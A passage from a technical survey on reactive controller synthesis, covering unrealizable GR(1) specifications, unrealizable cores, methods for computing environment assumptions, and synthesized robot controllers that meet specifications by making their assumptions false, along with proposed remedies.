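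Raman and Kress-Gazit built a version for robots, in which the user moves the robot by clicking on a map. In one example, the robot starts on the deck of a house and must visit the porch infinitely often. It must not be in the kitchen when it senses a person, or in the living room when it senses fire. The specification assumes the robot never senses both at once. The deck leads to the kitchen and the bedroom, and the bedroom leads to the deck and the living room. While the robot is on the deck, the environment shows it a person, which closes off the kitchen. If the robot moves to the bedroom, the environment switches to fire, which closes off the living room. The robot can move between the deck and the bedroom forever, but it never reaches the porch.

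Here the environment can defeat the robot only by responding to what it does. Suppose the environment had to fix the whole sequence of people and fires in advance, and the robot knew the sequence. If some step had no person, the robot could wait on the deck until that step and then go through the kitchen. If every step had a person, there would never be a fire, and the robot could go through the bedroom and the living room. So every input sequence has an acceptable output sequence, but the specification is still unrealizable.

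In simpler cases, such as the closed door, a single input sequence defeats every controller. Könighofer and colleagues call this a countertrace. An exact search for one can take too much computation, so they use a heuristic that starts from the counterstrategy and looks for inputs that work whatever the controller has done so far. It found a countertrace for about 80% of their specifications, and for all of them after the simplification described below. Their own impression was that countertraces are far easier to understand than full counterstrategies, but they did not test this on other engineers.

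The robot can also lose by running out of legal moves. Raman and Kress-Gazit call this deadlock and distinguish it from livelock, where the robot can keep moving but never reaches a goal. In their example of deadlock, a robot plays hide-and-seek and must never hide and count at the same time. If its sensor reports that it has found the other player while it is still counting, one rule requires it to start hiding and another requires it to keep counting. The environment can win on its first move because the specification doesn't rule out finding someone while counting, even though this would not normally happen.

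Large counterstrategies are hard to explore by hand. *A Symbolic Justice Violations Transition System for Unrealizable GR(1) Specifications* (Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert, 2017) replaces their individual states with a graph annotated with conditions that show how the environment forces a violation. On 14 unrealizable Lego-robot specifications and other benchmarks, the graph was usually much smaller than the ordinary counterstrategy, and it was orders of magnitude faster to compute.

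### Unrealizable cores

An unrealizable specification may have dozens of guarantees, most of them irrelevant to why it is unrealizable. An unrealizable core is a set of guarantees that is unrealizable together with the assumptions, but becomes realizable if any one guarantee is removed. The simplest way to find a core is to leave out one guarantee at a time and check realizability again. If the rest is still unrealizable, the guarantee stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. One pass is enough, because any controller that satisfies a set of guarantees also satisfies every subset of it.

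The door example without assumptions has five guarantees, counting the starting position and the rules of movement, so it takes five checks:

| Guarantee left out | Realizable without it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The robot starts at O | No | Leave out |
| It crosses between O and I only when the door is open | Yes, it can ignore the door | Put back |
| It never passes directly between O and T | Yes, it can go around the door through T | Put back |
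| GF O | Yes, it can start at I and stay there | Put back |
| GF I | Yes, it can start at O and stay there | Put back |

The remaining four guarantees form a core. Testing the guarantees in a different order can produce a different core. If the algorithm first leaves out GF O, the rest is still unrealizable, because a robot that starts at O cannot reach I. The starting position is then necessary, and the core consists of the starting position, the two rules of movement and GF I.

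Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, show why it helps to narrow the search to individual requirements. A robot starts at one end of a hallway and must reach a goal at the other end. It may not enter a region on the way while it senses a person, and it must always keep its camera on. The environment wins by making it sense a person all the time. Their earlier method would have highlighted all the safety requirements, but a core leaves out the one about the camera because it has nothing to do with the failure.

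Checking guarantees one by one is slow when there are thousands of them. Könighofer and colleagues used delta debugging, which splits the set into parts and checks whether one part, or everything except one part, is already unrealizable. If so, it discards the rest at once. Otherwise, it tries smaller parts. They also had to remove output signals that do not contribute to the problem, because removing guarantees gives the controller more freedom, which can make the game harder to follow. The combined method removed 85% of the formulas on average. For one arbiter with six bus masters, the graph of possible plays shrank from 715 nodes to 5.

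Delta debugging was faster than the one-by-one method on 14 of the 17 specifications. On one six-master arbiter, it took 18 seconds instead of 6,958. Könighofer and colleagues report a total of 1,660 seconds for delta debugging and 31,470 for the one-by-one method, a 19-fold improvement. These totals exclude a buffer with 100 senders, on which delta debugging took more than 40,000 seconds and the one-by-one method took 4,205. With that buffer included, delta debugging is slower in total. It can be much slower when it finds little to discard early on.

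Cores can also show why a controller does something its designer did not want. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' examples, an engineer simulates a bus arbiter for two masters and wants a signal called START to stay off as long as a certain input keeps changing. Adding this as a guarantee makes the specification unrealizable. The tool narrows the conflict to the new guarantee and three of the 66 formulas that describe the arbiter. Those three require that master 0 has the bus at first, that the bus changes hands only when START is on, and that master 1, infinitely often, either has the bus or is not requesting it. If the input keeps changing and master 1 keeps requesting the bus, START must stay off, so the arbiter can never give master 1 the bus.

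### More than one core

Maoz and Shalom developed a faster algorithm for GR(1), QuickCore, which minimizes the GF goals first, then the safety rules and finally the initial conditions. With fewer goals, each later check is usually much faster. On the student specifications for which delta debugging needed more than 100 seconds, QuickCore typically took about 1.5% as long. It was slower only on some specifications that took less than a tenth of a second. The cores it found contained, on average, about 5 of the roughly 25 guarantees.

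A single core may not be enough to repair a specification. Maoz and Shalom give the example of a lift that serves three floors. It starts at floor 1, must visit every floor infinitely often, and may not move up unless someone has pressed a button. If nobody presses one, the lift never leaves floor 1. QuickCore returns a core with three guarantees: the starting floor, the rule about moving up, and the requirement to visit floor 2. If an engineer drops the requirement to visit floor 2, the specification remains unrealizable because the lift still has to visit floor 3. The specification has six cores, and the rule about moving up is the only guarantee they all share, so a repair that changes only one guarantee must change that rule.

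A repair that changes only guarantees must weaken at least one guarantee in every core. Both cores of the door example contain the two movement rules and GF I, so dropping GF I is enough to repair the specification, but dropping GF O is not.

Maoz and Shalom's second algorithm, Punch, computes all the cores. It finds one, removes each of that core's guarantees from the specification in turn, and looks for another core in what is left. Of the 40 unrealizable student specifications, 28 had more than one core, and five had at least 50. Punch found every core for 36 of the 40 within ten minutes, but for only 6 of 30 larger hardware specifications. Maoz and Shalom did not test whether cores help engineers find their mistakes, and engineers may need help understanding a list of 50 cores.

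### When a safety shield cannot be built

A shield is a synthesized component that checks another agent's actions at runtime and blocks or corrects those that would break a specification. Shields for robots and drones often must handle positions, speeds and other numbers that can take infinitely many values. Like any other controller, a shield can be unrealizable, and then it offers no protection. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for short explanations of why a shield is unrealizable in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, because the environment's full strategy can be too complicated to read.

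In their first example, the environment chooses an integer x in each step, and the shield responds with an integer y. If x is less than 2, y must be greater than 1 in the next step. If x is at least 2, y must be less than x in the same step. The environment wins by choosing 1 and then 2, since no integer is both greater than 1 and less than 2. To find such a sequence, the method writes out the specification for a fixed number of steps k and asks a solver whether

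there are x₀, …, xₖ₋₁ such that, for all y₀, …, yₖ₋₁, the specification fails.

The answer is no for k = 1. For k = 2 it is yes, and the solver returns the values 1 and 2. Rodríguez and colleagues call this an unconditional explanation because the environment's choices do not depend on the shield's. It is a countertrace that ends as soon as the shield has lost.

Some specifications have no unconditional explanation. The method can then let the environment's inputs depend on the shield's earlier responses, by searching for an x₀ such that for every y₀ there is an x₁, and so on. For an unrealizable safety specification, this search succeeds if k is large enough. Conditional explanations can also be shorter than unconditional ones. In one example, the environment needs four steps to win with a fixed sequence but only two if it can react to the sign of the shield's first response. An engineer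 may still prefer the longer explanation because it is simpler.

Both searches can run directly on formulas about numbers, or on a translation into purely Boolean formulas. Rodríguez and colleagues tested sixteen versions of eight industrial benchmarks. For unconditional explanations of up to 100 steps, the Boolean search took 8 to 14 seconds and the direct one took 11 to 19. They conclude that translating soon saves time, but the Boolean times exclude the translation itself, which takes another 3 to 7 seconds. With translation included, the two methods are about equally fast at 100 steps, and the direct one is faster at 50 or fewer. Conditional explanations take far longer to find. Even with the Boolean method, a search of up to 10 steps took between 6 and 90 minutes, and half of the 16 searches of up to 20 steps gave no result.

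Rodríguez and colleagues also describe a drone that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. In an unconditional explanation, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does. In their simulation, the wind can move the drone by up to 0.6 units per step along each axis, while the drone's own control can move it by at most 0.5. In a conditional explanation, the drone recovers from one gust, but a stronger one then pushes it the opposite way. The engineer might decide that real wind does not change direction so abruptly and exclude such changes from the specification.

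### Three ways to respond

An engineer can respond to an unrealizable specification by assuming more about the environment (for example, by excluding such winds), requiring less of the controller, or giving the controller new abilities. For the patrol task, the engineer could assume that the door opens infinitely often, drop the requirement to visit I, or fit the robot with a device that opens the door.

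Adding an assumption keeps all the guarantees, but they hold only if the assumption is true. *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, 2019) shows how tools can suggest assumptions, but an assumption can make a specification realizable without being reasonable. Raman and Kress-Gazit describe an extreme case in which the assumptions contradict each other. Every controller then satisfies the specification, and the tool returns one that leaves the robot standing on the porch forever. Their software warns the user about such trivial controllers.

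Weakening a controller's guarantees avoids relying on the environment, but it can give up more than necessary. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* discusses an arbiter that must eventually answer every request but must not grant access while a user has locked the bus. If the user may keep the bus locked forever, no controller can do both. An earlier repair method dropped the rule against granting access to a locked bus, so the new controller could ignore the lock. Assuming only that the bus is unlocked infinitely often would have preserved every guarantee. An engineer can also keep a guarantee as a goal and ask for a controller that satisfies it whenever the environment allows. However, Bloem and colleagues note that standard synthesis just returns "unrealizable" when no controller can meet the full specification.

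New abilities can be sensors as well as actions. The robot that cannot see the door needs only a door sensor to patrol successfully, provided the door opens infinitely often. For robots that lack a physical skill, *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level*, by Pacheck, Konidaris and Kress-Gazit, presents a tool that suggests skills that would make the task possible. New sensors and skills still have to be built, so adding them can be the most expensive response. The best response depends on what the designer wants, and Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a tool cannot choose it automatically.

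## Finding assumptions that make a specification achievable

An engineer who wants to repair an unrealizable specification by adding an assumption needs a stronger test than realizability alone, because even the contradictory assumption "false" makes the specification realizable.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute assumptions from the specification alone. They call an assumption sufficient if some controller meets the guarantees whenever the assumption holds. The environment must also be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the controller does, which excludes "false" and any assumption the controller could violate by itself. Of the assumptions that meet both conditions, they look for one that is as weak as possible.

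Their main example simplifies a hardware specification that they had found hard to analyze. The controller must answer every request with a grant in some later step. In the step after a cancel signal or a grant, it may not issue a grant. The environment wins by sending cancel forever. Several assumptions look like a remedy:

| Assumption | Effect |
|---|---|
| G ¬cancel | Sufficient, but the controller can ignore the cancel signal altogether |
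| GF ¬cancel | Sufficient, but requires pauses in the cancel signal even if nobody makes a request |
| G(request → F ¬cancel) | Not sufficient |
| G(request → XF ¬cancel) | Sufficient, requires a pause after each request |
| G(request → XF(¬cancel ∨ grant)) | Sufficient, requires a pause only if no grant has come |

The third assumption fails because the pause may come in the same step as the request. In this example, the controller chooses each step's output before it sees that step's input. Suppose a request arrives in step 0 without a cancel. If the controller issues a grant in step 1, the environment makes a second request in that step, again without a cancel, and then sends cancel forever. The controller cannot answer the second request in step 2 because it has just issued a grant, and it cannot answer later because of the cancels. If it waits in step 1 instead, the environment starts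 cancelling at once and the first request never gets a grant.

Sometimes there is no weakest sufficient assumption. Suppose the controller must keep an output on until input 1 arrives, or keep it off until input 2 arrives. Assuming that input 1 eventually arrives is sufficient, and so is assuming that input 2 does. A weakest assumption would have to allow every input sequence that either of these allows, so it could guarantee only that one of the two inputs arrives. That isn't sufficient, because the controller may have to turn its output on or off before either input arrives, and then only the other input might arrive.

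### Forbidden moves and fair moves

Chatterjee and colleagues work on the game graph instead of comparing formulas. They first add a safety assumption that forbids some of the environment's moves, then a liveness assumption that requires the environment to make some of its other moves fairly.

The safety step starts from the cooperative winning region, the set of states from which the two players could satisfy the specification if they worked together. The algorithm forbids exactly the environment moves that leave this region. In the earlier safety game, the robot must never be inside while the door is open. Suppose it starts at T behind a closed door. The cooperative region consists of O-open, O-closed, I-closed and T-closed. The environment can force a violation only by opening the door while the robot is at T, so the algorithm assumes that the door stays closed in the step after the robot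 has been at T. The algorithm has thus computed the blocking assumption from the original example.

The set of forbidden moves is unique and can be found in polynomial time. It is unique because a move is forbidden only if the controller could not complete the task afterwards, even with the environment's full cooperation. An algorithm that only minimizes the number of forbidden moves can find several equally small sets, and Chatterjee and colleagues give an example where one of them leaves the controller only one way to behave.

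For the patrol task, the safety step forbids nothing, since from every state the players can still complete the patrol together. The difficulty is that the environment may never open the door. A fair move is one that the environment must make infinitely often if it has the opportunity infinitely often. Only the robot's position matters for what can happen next, so the environment has six moves: opening or closing the door with the robot at O, I or T. The algorithm starts by requiring all six to be fair and drops one requirement at a time, keeping the change if the specification remains realizable. It can drop both requirements at T and both about closing the door. It has to keep the other two, because if opening the door is fair only at O, the environment can let the robot in and then lock it in forever. The result is

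(GF O → GF(O ∧ X open)) ∧ (GF I → GF(I ∧ X open)).

Under the computed assumption, if the robot is at O infinitely often, the door must open infinitely often in the step right after the robot was at O, and likewise for I. Neither this assumption nor the opening assumption GF open implies the other. The computed assumption allows the door to stay closed forever if the robot settles at T, which GF open forbids. But GF open allows a door that opens only when the robot has just been at T, which the computed assumption forbids if the robot keeps returning to I.

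Dropping requirements one by one produces a locally minimal set, meaning that no remaining requirement can be dropped, but a different set might be smaller. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a game that has a small enough set of fair moves exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Each test in the one-by-one search is much easier. Chatterjee and colleagues make the fair choices random, since a random choice repeated forever produces every option infinitely often with probability one. They then test whether the controller wins this game with probability one. For goals of the form GF p, the test takes time quadratic in the size of the game.

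However, assumptions expressed as game moves can be hard to understand. For the request-and-cancel specification, the algorithm returned an automaton that Chatterjee and colleagues could not express as an LTL formula. This automaton led to a working controller, but it was not the weakest sufficient assumption.

### Refining assumptions with counterstrategies

Most later work searches for formulas, usually within GR(1), which cannot directly express the implications in the patrol assumption just computed. Each candidate formula is an initial condition, an invariant (a safety rule) or a fairness condition of the form GF p.

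Tools usually search for assumptions in a loop. A tool extracts a counterstrategy, proposes assumptions that the counterstrategy violates, adds one and checks realizability again. If the specification is still unrealizable, the tool repeats the loop with a new counterstrategy. Li, Dworkin and Seshia used such a loop in *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis* (2011). *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) attributes the quality of such mined assumptions to a library of formula templates and to scenarios supplied by the user. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, define a refinement as consistent if some trace satisfies both the old and the new assumptions. Cavezza and Alrajeh (2017) generate candidates by interpolation, which extracts a reason why two formulas contradict each other.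 In their method, one formula describes a run of the counterstrategy and the other describes the guarantees.

In the door example without assumptions, the counterstrategy keeps the door closed. One formula that excludes it is the initial condition "the door is open in step 0". The tool adds this and checks again. The robot starts at O and cannot cross before step 1, so the environment opens the door in step 0 and keeps it closed afterwards. The tool then adds GF open, which excludes the new counterstrategy and makes the specification realizable. It returns both assumptions, although GF open would have been enough.

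*Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) attributes such redundancy to how the search works. Each round can propose several assumptions, so the search builds a tree in which each node adds one assumption to its parent. It never goes back along a branch to check whether an earlier assumption has become unnecessary.

The trees can get large. For the AMBA bus arbiter, Cavezza and Alrajeh's method produced 9 sets of assumptions with two bus masters, 17 with four and 158 with eight. The eight-master specification has 55 Boolean variables, 28 initial assumptions and 157 guarantees. An engineer choosing among 158 sets needs some way to rank them.

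### Ranking candidates by weakness

The standard way to rank assumptions is by implication. If assumption A implies assumption B but B does not imply A, B is weaker and therefore preferable. But often neither implies the other. For example, "device 1 requests the bus infinitely often" seems less restrictive than "devices 2 and 3 both request it infinitely often", but each allows behaviors that the other forbids.

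*A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2018) compares the weakness of such assumptions numerically, using the Hausdorff dimension, a notion of size from fractal geometry. For an invariant, the dimension measures how fast the number of allowed finite traces grows with their length, on a scale where 1 means no restriction. Three Boolean variables a, b and c have eight possible combinations per step. G(a ∧ b) allows two of them, so its dimension is log₈ 2 = 1/3. G c allows four, so its dimension is log₈ 4 = 2/3. G c is therefore weaker by this measure, although neither formula implies the other.

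Fairness conditions exclude no finite trace, so GF open has dimension 1, the same as no assumption at all. To tell such cases apart, the measure uses a pair (d₁, d₂), where d₁ is the dimension of what the assumptions allow and d₂ is the dimension of what their fairness conditions exclude. The assumption with the higher d₁ is weaker, and if d₁ is equal, the one with the lower d₂ is weaker.

For a lift with three floors, Cavezza and colleagues report these values for the original assumptions plus one more:

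| Added assumption | d₁ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses a button at least every second step | 0.7746 | 0 |
| Someone presses button 1 infinitely often | 0.7925 | 0.695 |
| Someone presses button 2 or 3 infinitely often | 0.7925 | 0.5975 |
| Someone presses some button infinitely often | 0.7925 | 0.5 |

The assumptions become weaker from top to bottom. Implication cannot order the middle two, but the measure favors the one that leaves a choice of buttons. For the bus arbiter with two masters, implication ordered 23 of the 36 pairs of assumption sets, and the measure ordered 32. With four masters, implication ordered 94 of 136 pairs, and the measure ordered 108. With eight masters, computing the measure for all 158 sets took 15 hours. In the same time, implication checks covered only a small fraction of the 12,403 pairs.

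The measure can also give two assumptions the same value when one is strictly stronger than the other. "The door is always closed" is stronger than "once closed, the door stays closed", but both have dimension 0, because even the second allows only n + 1 traces of length n. Cavezza and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with two invariants if the weaker one is strongly connected, which roughly means that the environment can always return to where it started.

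A more serious limitation is that the measure counts how many behaviors an assumption allows, regardless of which ones actually occur, so a weak assumption can still be implausible. Cavezza and colleagues also consider a lift that stops when an alarm sounds. They compare the assumption that the alarm never sounds with the assumption that nobody ever presses button 1, this time counting the joint behaviors of lift and environment. The no-alarm assumption is weaker, with a d₁ of 0.3746 against 0.3694. They consider this sensible because it rules out only runs that end with the lift stopped. But people install alarms because they expect them to sound some day.

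### Permissive assumptions

*Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nayak, 2026) replaces minimality with permissiveness. An assumption is permissive if every trace that satisfies the guarantees also satisfies the assumption, so it never rules out a way of succeeding. The thesis builds on *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) and calls a permissive assumption adequately permissive if it is also sufficient and the environment can always satisfy it.

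Assuming that particular moves are fair can exclude runs in which the robot succeeds. Suppose two doors, A and B, stand side by side in the robot's doorway, and the environment opens at most one of them in each step. Requiring door A to open infinitely often is sufficient, but it excludes runs in which A is jammed and the robot patrols successfully through B. Nayak instead uses live groups. A live group is a set of environment moves, at least one of which must happen infinitely often if the opportunities keep arising. If "open A" and "open B" are in one group, the environment may use either door.

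For a goal that the controller must reach infinitely often, the algorithm works backwards, collecting all states from which the controller can force a visit to the goal. When it can add no more, it makes a live group out of all the environment moves that lead from the remaining states into the collected ones. It then adds the states where those moves start and repeats. As before, it forbids environment moves that leave the cooperative winning region. Some goals also require the assumption that the environment makes certain moves only finitely often. For example, if the door must eventually stay closed for good, the environment has to stop opening it, and no requirement to make other moves fairly can express that.

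The algorithm takes time on the order of n⁴ for a parity game with n states. It avoids the NP-hard problem because it does not look for the smallest set of requirements. Nayak compared it with the method of Chatterjee and colleagues on 230 games from the synthesis competition. The original tool for that method was no longer available, so Nayak reimplemented it and changed its stopping rule, which made it faster.

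| | Nayak's tool (SImPA) | Earlier method (GIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 64.8 s | 1,079 s |
| Ran out of time (one hour) | 0 | 59 |
| Found no assumption | 0 | 20 |

SImPA was faster on every game. On an arbiter with two clients, it took 0.01 seconds to compute an assumption that was similar to one researchers wrote by hand, but more permissive. In one situation where the handwritten assumption allows the clients only a single move, the computed one requires only that they eventually make that move.

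### What if the assumption is false?

All these methods derive assumptions from what the controller needs, so the computation doesn't guarantee that they are true. One candidate assumption for the two-master bus arbiter is that if master 1 requests the bus, then in the next step either the current transfer is finished or master 1 has stopped requesting. This is false whenever a transfer takes longer and master 1 keeps requesting, and the controller's guarantees then no longer apply. A tool that makes a specification realizable by adding a false assumption may be worse than one that reports failure, because the engineer now has a controller and a proof and may wrongly trust them.

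The simplest approach is to ask the engineer whether the assumption holds. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest using computed assumptions to understand a specification and generate test cases, as well as to repair it. Asking the engineer works if they can read the assumption and know the answer. It works less well when the assumption is an automaton that has no LTL formula, or when there are 158 alternatives. Scenarios of known environment behavior can help by eliminating candidates that contradict them, but no finite recording can refute a liveness assumption such as GF open.

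Another assumption, which sounds more harmless, is that the environment has a limited number of states. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* describes work that assumes only this, which makes some unrealizable specifications realizable without any claim about particular events. This assumption does not help the patrolling robot, since a door that stays closed forever needs only one state.

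A stronger reply is to require the assumption to be permissive, meaning that every run that violates it also violates the guarantees. The assumption is then never stricter than success requires. But when a run violates the assumption, a different controller might still have succeeded. Suppose doors A and B are now at opposite ends of the building, and the robot has to choose where to wait. The assumption requires the door where it waits to open again and again. Under this assumption, a robot that always waits at A wins, and so does one that always waits at B. If A is jammed and B works, the first robot fails and the second succeeds, but the assumption gives no reason to choose the second.

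Sometimes the engineer can make the assumption true. In a system of several components, each component's environment is mostly the other components, so the engineer can make an assumption about them part of their specifications. Nayak wants permissive assumptions mainly because the other components have their own goals, and an assumption that excludes some successful runs may exclude the only ones that suit every component. Nayak applies the same idea to people, with a robot that adapts to what a person does and asks for help only when it cannot make progress otherwise. The engineer can't use this approach to make assumptions true about wind, or about a passer-by who hasn't agreed to anything.

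### Controllers whose moves carry predictions

An engineer can also check an assumption against a model of the surroundings. *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) splits the controller's surroundings into two parts. The plant is the part the engineer can model, such as walls, machinery or another robot. The external environment is the rest, and it remains an adversary. The method computes a universal controller from the specification alone. This controller attaches a "prophecy" to each possible output, which is a condition on the plant's future behavior under which that output is safe. For a particular plant, an algorithm checks these conditions and keeps only the outputs whose conditions hold.

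In the introductory example, the controller must output the same value as the plant at every step for as long as the external environment keeps its own signal on. No single controller works for all plants, because the controller must choose its output before seeing the plant's. The universal controller attaches the prediction "the plant will output true" to the output true, and the prediction "the plant will output false" to the output false.

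For a robot that must never be inside while the door is open, the move from I to T would come with the prediction that the door will stay closed in the next step. The robot can then return to I and leave from there as soon as the door opens. A door that locks whenever something stands at T always passes the check, while a door on a timer passes only when it is not about to open. The prediction has to hold only for this door when the robot is about to make this move, whereas the blocking assumption applied to every door at every moment.

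For safety specifications, Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that the method finds a controller for every plant that has one, and that the universal controller preserves every correct controller for each such plant. If the plant changes, only the checks have to be repeated, and if no controller exists for a plant, the failed predictions indicate why. The method also scales better to large plants. In tests with a robot that had to avoid walls and a second robot in a maze, ordinary synthesis quickly became too slow as the maze grew because it builds the whole combination of plant and specification, while the new method explores only as much of the plant as it needs. On 68 competition benchmarks with small plants, the two approaches took about the same time.

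The predictions can be complicated, since in general each is an automaton that accepts or rejects whole plants. Nayak's thesis describes a way to learn short formulas for them from a few representative plants, and the tool then verifies these formulas on new plants. The method of Finkbeiner and colleagues covers only safety specifications, so it cannot handle the patrol task, which assumes that the door keeps opening. The check also relies on the model of the plant. If the model includes a lock that nobody has installed, the move to T passes the check even though the real door may still open.

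## Controllers that succeed by making their assumptions false

An implication is true whenever its first part is false. A controller can therefore satisfy "assumptions → guarantees" either by doing its task or by making an assumption false. The second is possible whenever the controller's outputs affect what the environment can do, and synthesis algorithms accept it as correct.

The door robot can win this way by crossing to I once, stepping to T and staying there forever. The blocking assumption then requires the door to be closed in every later step, while the opening assumption requires it to open infinitely often. The environment cannot satisfy both, so one assumption fails and the implication is true, even though the robot never visits O or I again. *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) uses this case to show that the implication gives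 a controller an incentive to work against its assumptions.

The GR(1) algorithm does not prevent this, because it ranks waiting for a door to open and holding it shut equally. Without the blocking assumption, T-closed joined Y for goal O one round after I-closed. With the assumption, T-closed joins in the first round, together with I-closed, because the robot can wait at T forever behind a closed door. A waiting controller may move between states of the same round, so a robot waiting at I for the door to open may step to T and never come back.

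Synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that meet their specification by making its assumptions false, according to *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019). In one of the paper's examples, two robots share a maze of three by two cells, and the GR(1) tool slugs synthesizes a controller for one of them. Each robot has to keep visiting two opposite corners, and both have to pass through the middle cells. The specification assumes that the other robot visits its own corners infinitely often, so it always clears the middle eventually. A sensible controller would let it pass and then go. The controller from slugs waits until the other robot has moved to the upper part of the maze, then parks forever in the lower left corner, which the other robot needs to visit, so the assumption fails. If the other robot does not set off at once, the controller parks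 in the middle passage.

### Four goals for a controller

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem and colleagues compare such a controller to a football coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided that no player suffers an injury. The coach can keep the promise by working hard, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. They propose four goals for a controller:

- **Be correct.** Satisfy the guarantees if the environment satisfies the assumptions.
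- **Don't be lazy.** Satisfy the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail. A flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes at a time should not stop serving all of them when one too many arrives.
- **Never give up.** If no controller can satisfy the guarantees against every environment behavior, satisfy them when the environment allows it. The same system may cope with far more planes as long as they do not all signal an emergency at once.
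- **Cooperate.** Where possible, allow or help the environment to satisfy the assumptions.

Standard synthesis pursues only the first goal. Bloem and colleagues illustrate the difference by scoring the four possible outcomes of a run. Only the order of the scores matters.

| Outcome | Standard synthesis | Cooperative view |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and guarantees hold | 1 | 1 |
| Only the guarantees hold | 1 | 0.75 |
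| Only the assumptions hold | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither holds | 1 | 0 |

A robot that blocks the door forever does as well on the standard scores as one that patrols. It ranks last on the cooperative scores, below even a robot that fails at its task while the assumptions hold. The cooperative scores suit systems with several components, where one component's assumptions describe what the others are supposed to do, so a component that makes its assumptions fail damages the whole system. Bloem and colleagues concede that a designer may want the controller to make its assumptions fail when it faces a real opponent. None of the eleven approaches they compared met all four goals.

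### What the strict reading rules out

GR(1) tools already use a stricter condition than the plain implication. The controller must obey its safety rules for as long as the environment obeys its own, even if a liveness assumption eventually fails.

Bloem and colleagues give a small example in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*. The environment must keep its input x on and make x equal to the output y infinitely often. The controller must keep y equal to x and turn y off infinitely often, which is impossible while x stays on. Under the plain implication, the controller can win by always setting y to the opposite of x. This breaks its own safety rule, but it also makes an assumption false because x and y are never equal. Under the strict reading, the controller loses, so the specification is unrealizable. Bloem and colleagues prefer this result because it alerts the engineer to the problem.

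The second example depends on which player fails first. Each player must raise its own counter at every step, but the environment's counter stops at 10 and the controller's at 5. The plain implication is realizable because the environment must eventually fail. The strict version is unrealizable because the controller fails earlier. If the limits are swapped, both versions are realizable.

The strict reading helps only with guarantees that fail at a definite moment. Bloem and colleagues demonstrate this with an arbiter that assumes that requests arrive infinitely often and that after each request no new one arrives before a grant. The arbiter can make the first assumption false by never granting anything, since the environment may then make only one request. If the guarantee is a grant in the step after each request, the strict reading rules out this strategy, because the first missing grant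 breaks a safety rule while the environment has broken none. But if the guarantee is only that each request eventually gets a grant, the arbiter never breaks a safety rule and still wins under the strict reading.

The door robot wins for the same reason. Standing at T breaks none of the movement rules. GF O and GF I are liveness properties, so there is no step at which the robot has definitely failed to patrol.

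### Assumptions that the environment can enforce

Chatterjee and colleagues compute only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the controller does. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) makes this requirement part of the definition of an environment assumption. Each of the door robot's two assumptions qualifies on its own, since the environment can open the door in every step or keep it closed in every step. Their conjunction does not qualify, because the robot can go to T once it has entered, and an engineer who checks the assumptions one at a time will miss this.

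One repair is to weaken the opening assumption to GF(open ∨ T), which requires that, infinitely often, the door is open or the robot is at T. The environment can enforce both this and the blocking assumption by opening the door whenever the robot was not at T in the previous step. If the robot now stays at T forever, the assumptions hold, so the robot has failed. The strategy "cross if the door is open, otherwise stay" still works. But Ehlers and colleagues warn that a specification may need many such exceptions, which can be hard to find, so adding them by hand would defeat the purpose of synthesis.

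D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010), in *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*, propose a stronger condition, assumption compatibility, which requires that the environment be able to enforce the assumptions from every state of its model, not only the initial one. Suppose the environment first chooses between a sliding door, which nothing can block, and a swinging door, to which the blocking assumption applies. The assumptions satisfy the 2018 definition because the environment can enforce them by choosing the sliding door. They are not compatible, because the robot can block the swinging door if the environment chooses it.

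If the assumptions are compatible, every controller that satisfies the specification is "assumption-preserving", meaning it always leaves the environment a way to satisfy the assumptions. D'Ippolito and colleagues also considered a weaker standard, which allows a controller to make the assumptions fail if no other correct controller could have avoided it at that point. A controller can exploit this exception by first moving into a position where every correct controller has to make the assumptions fail.

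The main example from D'Ippolito and colleagues violates their compatibility condition. A robot arm in a factory moves products between an oven, a drill and a press. It must keep finishing products of two types, on the assumption that raw products of both types keep arriving. To keep the model finite, the example returns finished products to the factory as raw ones. The arm can therefore stop the arrivals by not finishing anything. This makes the assumption false, so a controller that does nothing counts as correct. D'Ippolito and colleagues suggest assuming only that every finished product eventually comes back.

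Compatibility is sufficient for good behavior but not necessary, and Bloem and colleagues call the condition rather strong. For example, a robot that crosses a doorway whenever it can will never block the door, yet its specification violates compatibility because a different controller could block it.

### The well-separation test

A specification is well-separated if the controller cannot force the environment to break its assumptions. *Realizability Is Not Enough* describes a test that uses the ordinary GR(1) algorithm:

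1. Keep all the assumptions.
2. Drop the controller's initial conditions and safety rules.
3. Replace its liveness guarantees with an impossible one, GF false.
4. Compute the winning region.

No run can satisfy GF false, so the controller can win only if an assumption fails. If the controller can win from some state that the environment can reach, the specification is not well-separated.

In the door example, T-closed joins in the first round because the robot can stay there, which prevents the door from opening. The other five states join in the next two rounds because the robot, no longer bound by its movement rules, can go to T from anywhere. The robot can therefore force a violation from every state.

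Because the test does not cover the controller's own rules, it can also flag a specification that no controller can exploit. For example, an engineer could add a rule that the robot must never stand at T. Under the strict reading, this rule would stop the robot from blocking the door, but the specification would still fail the test.

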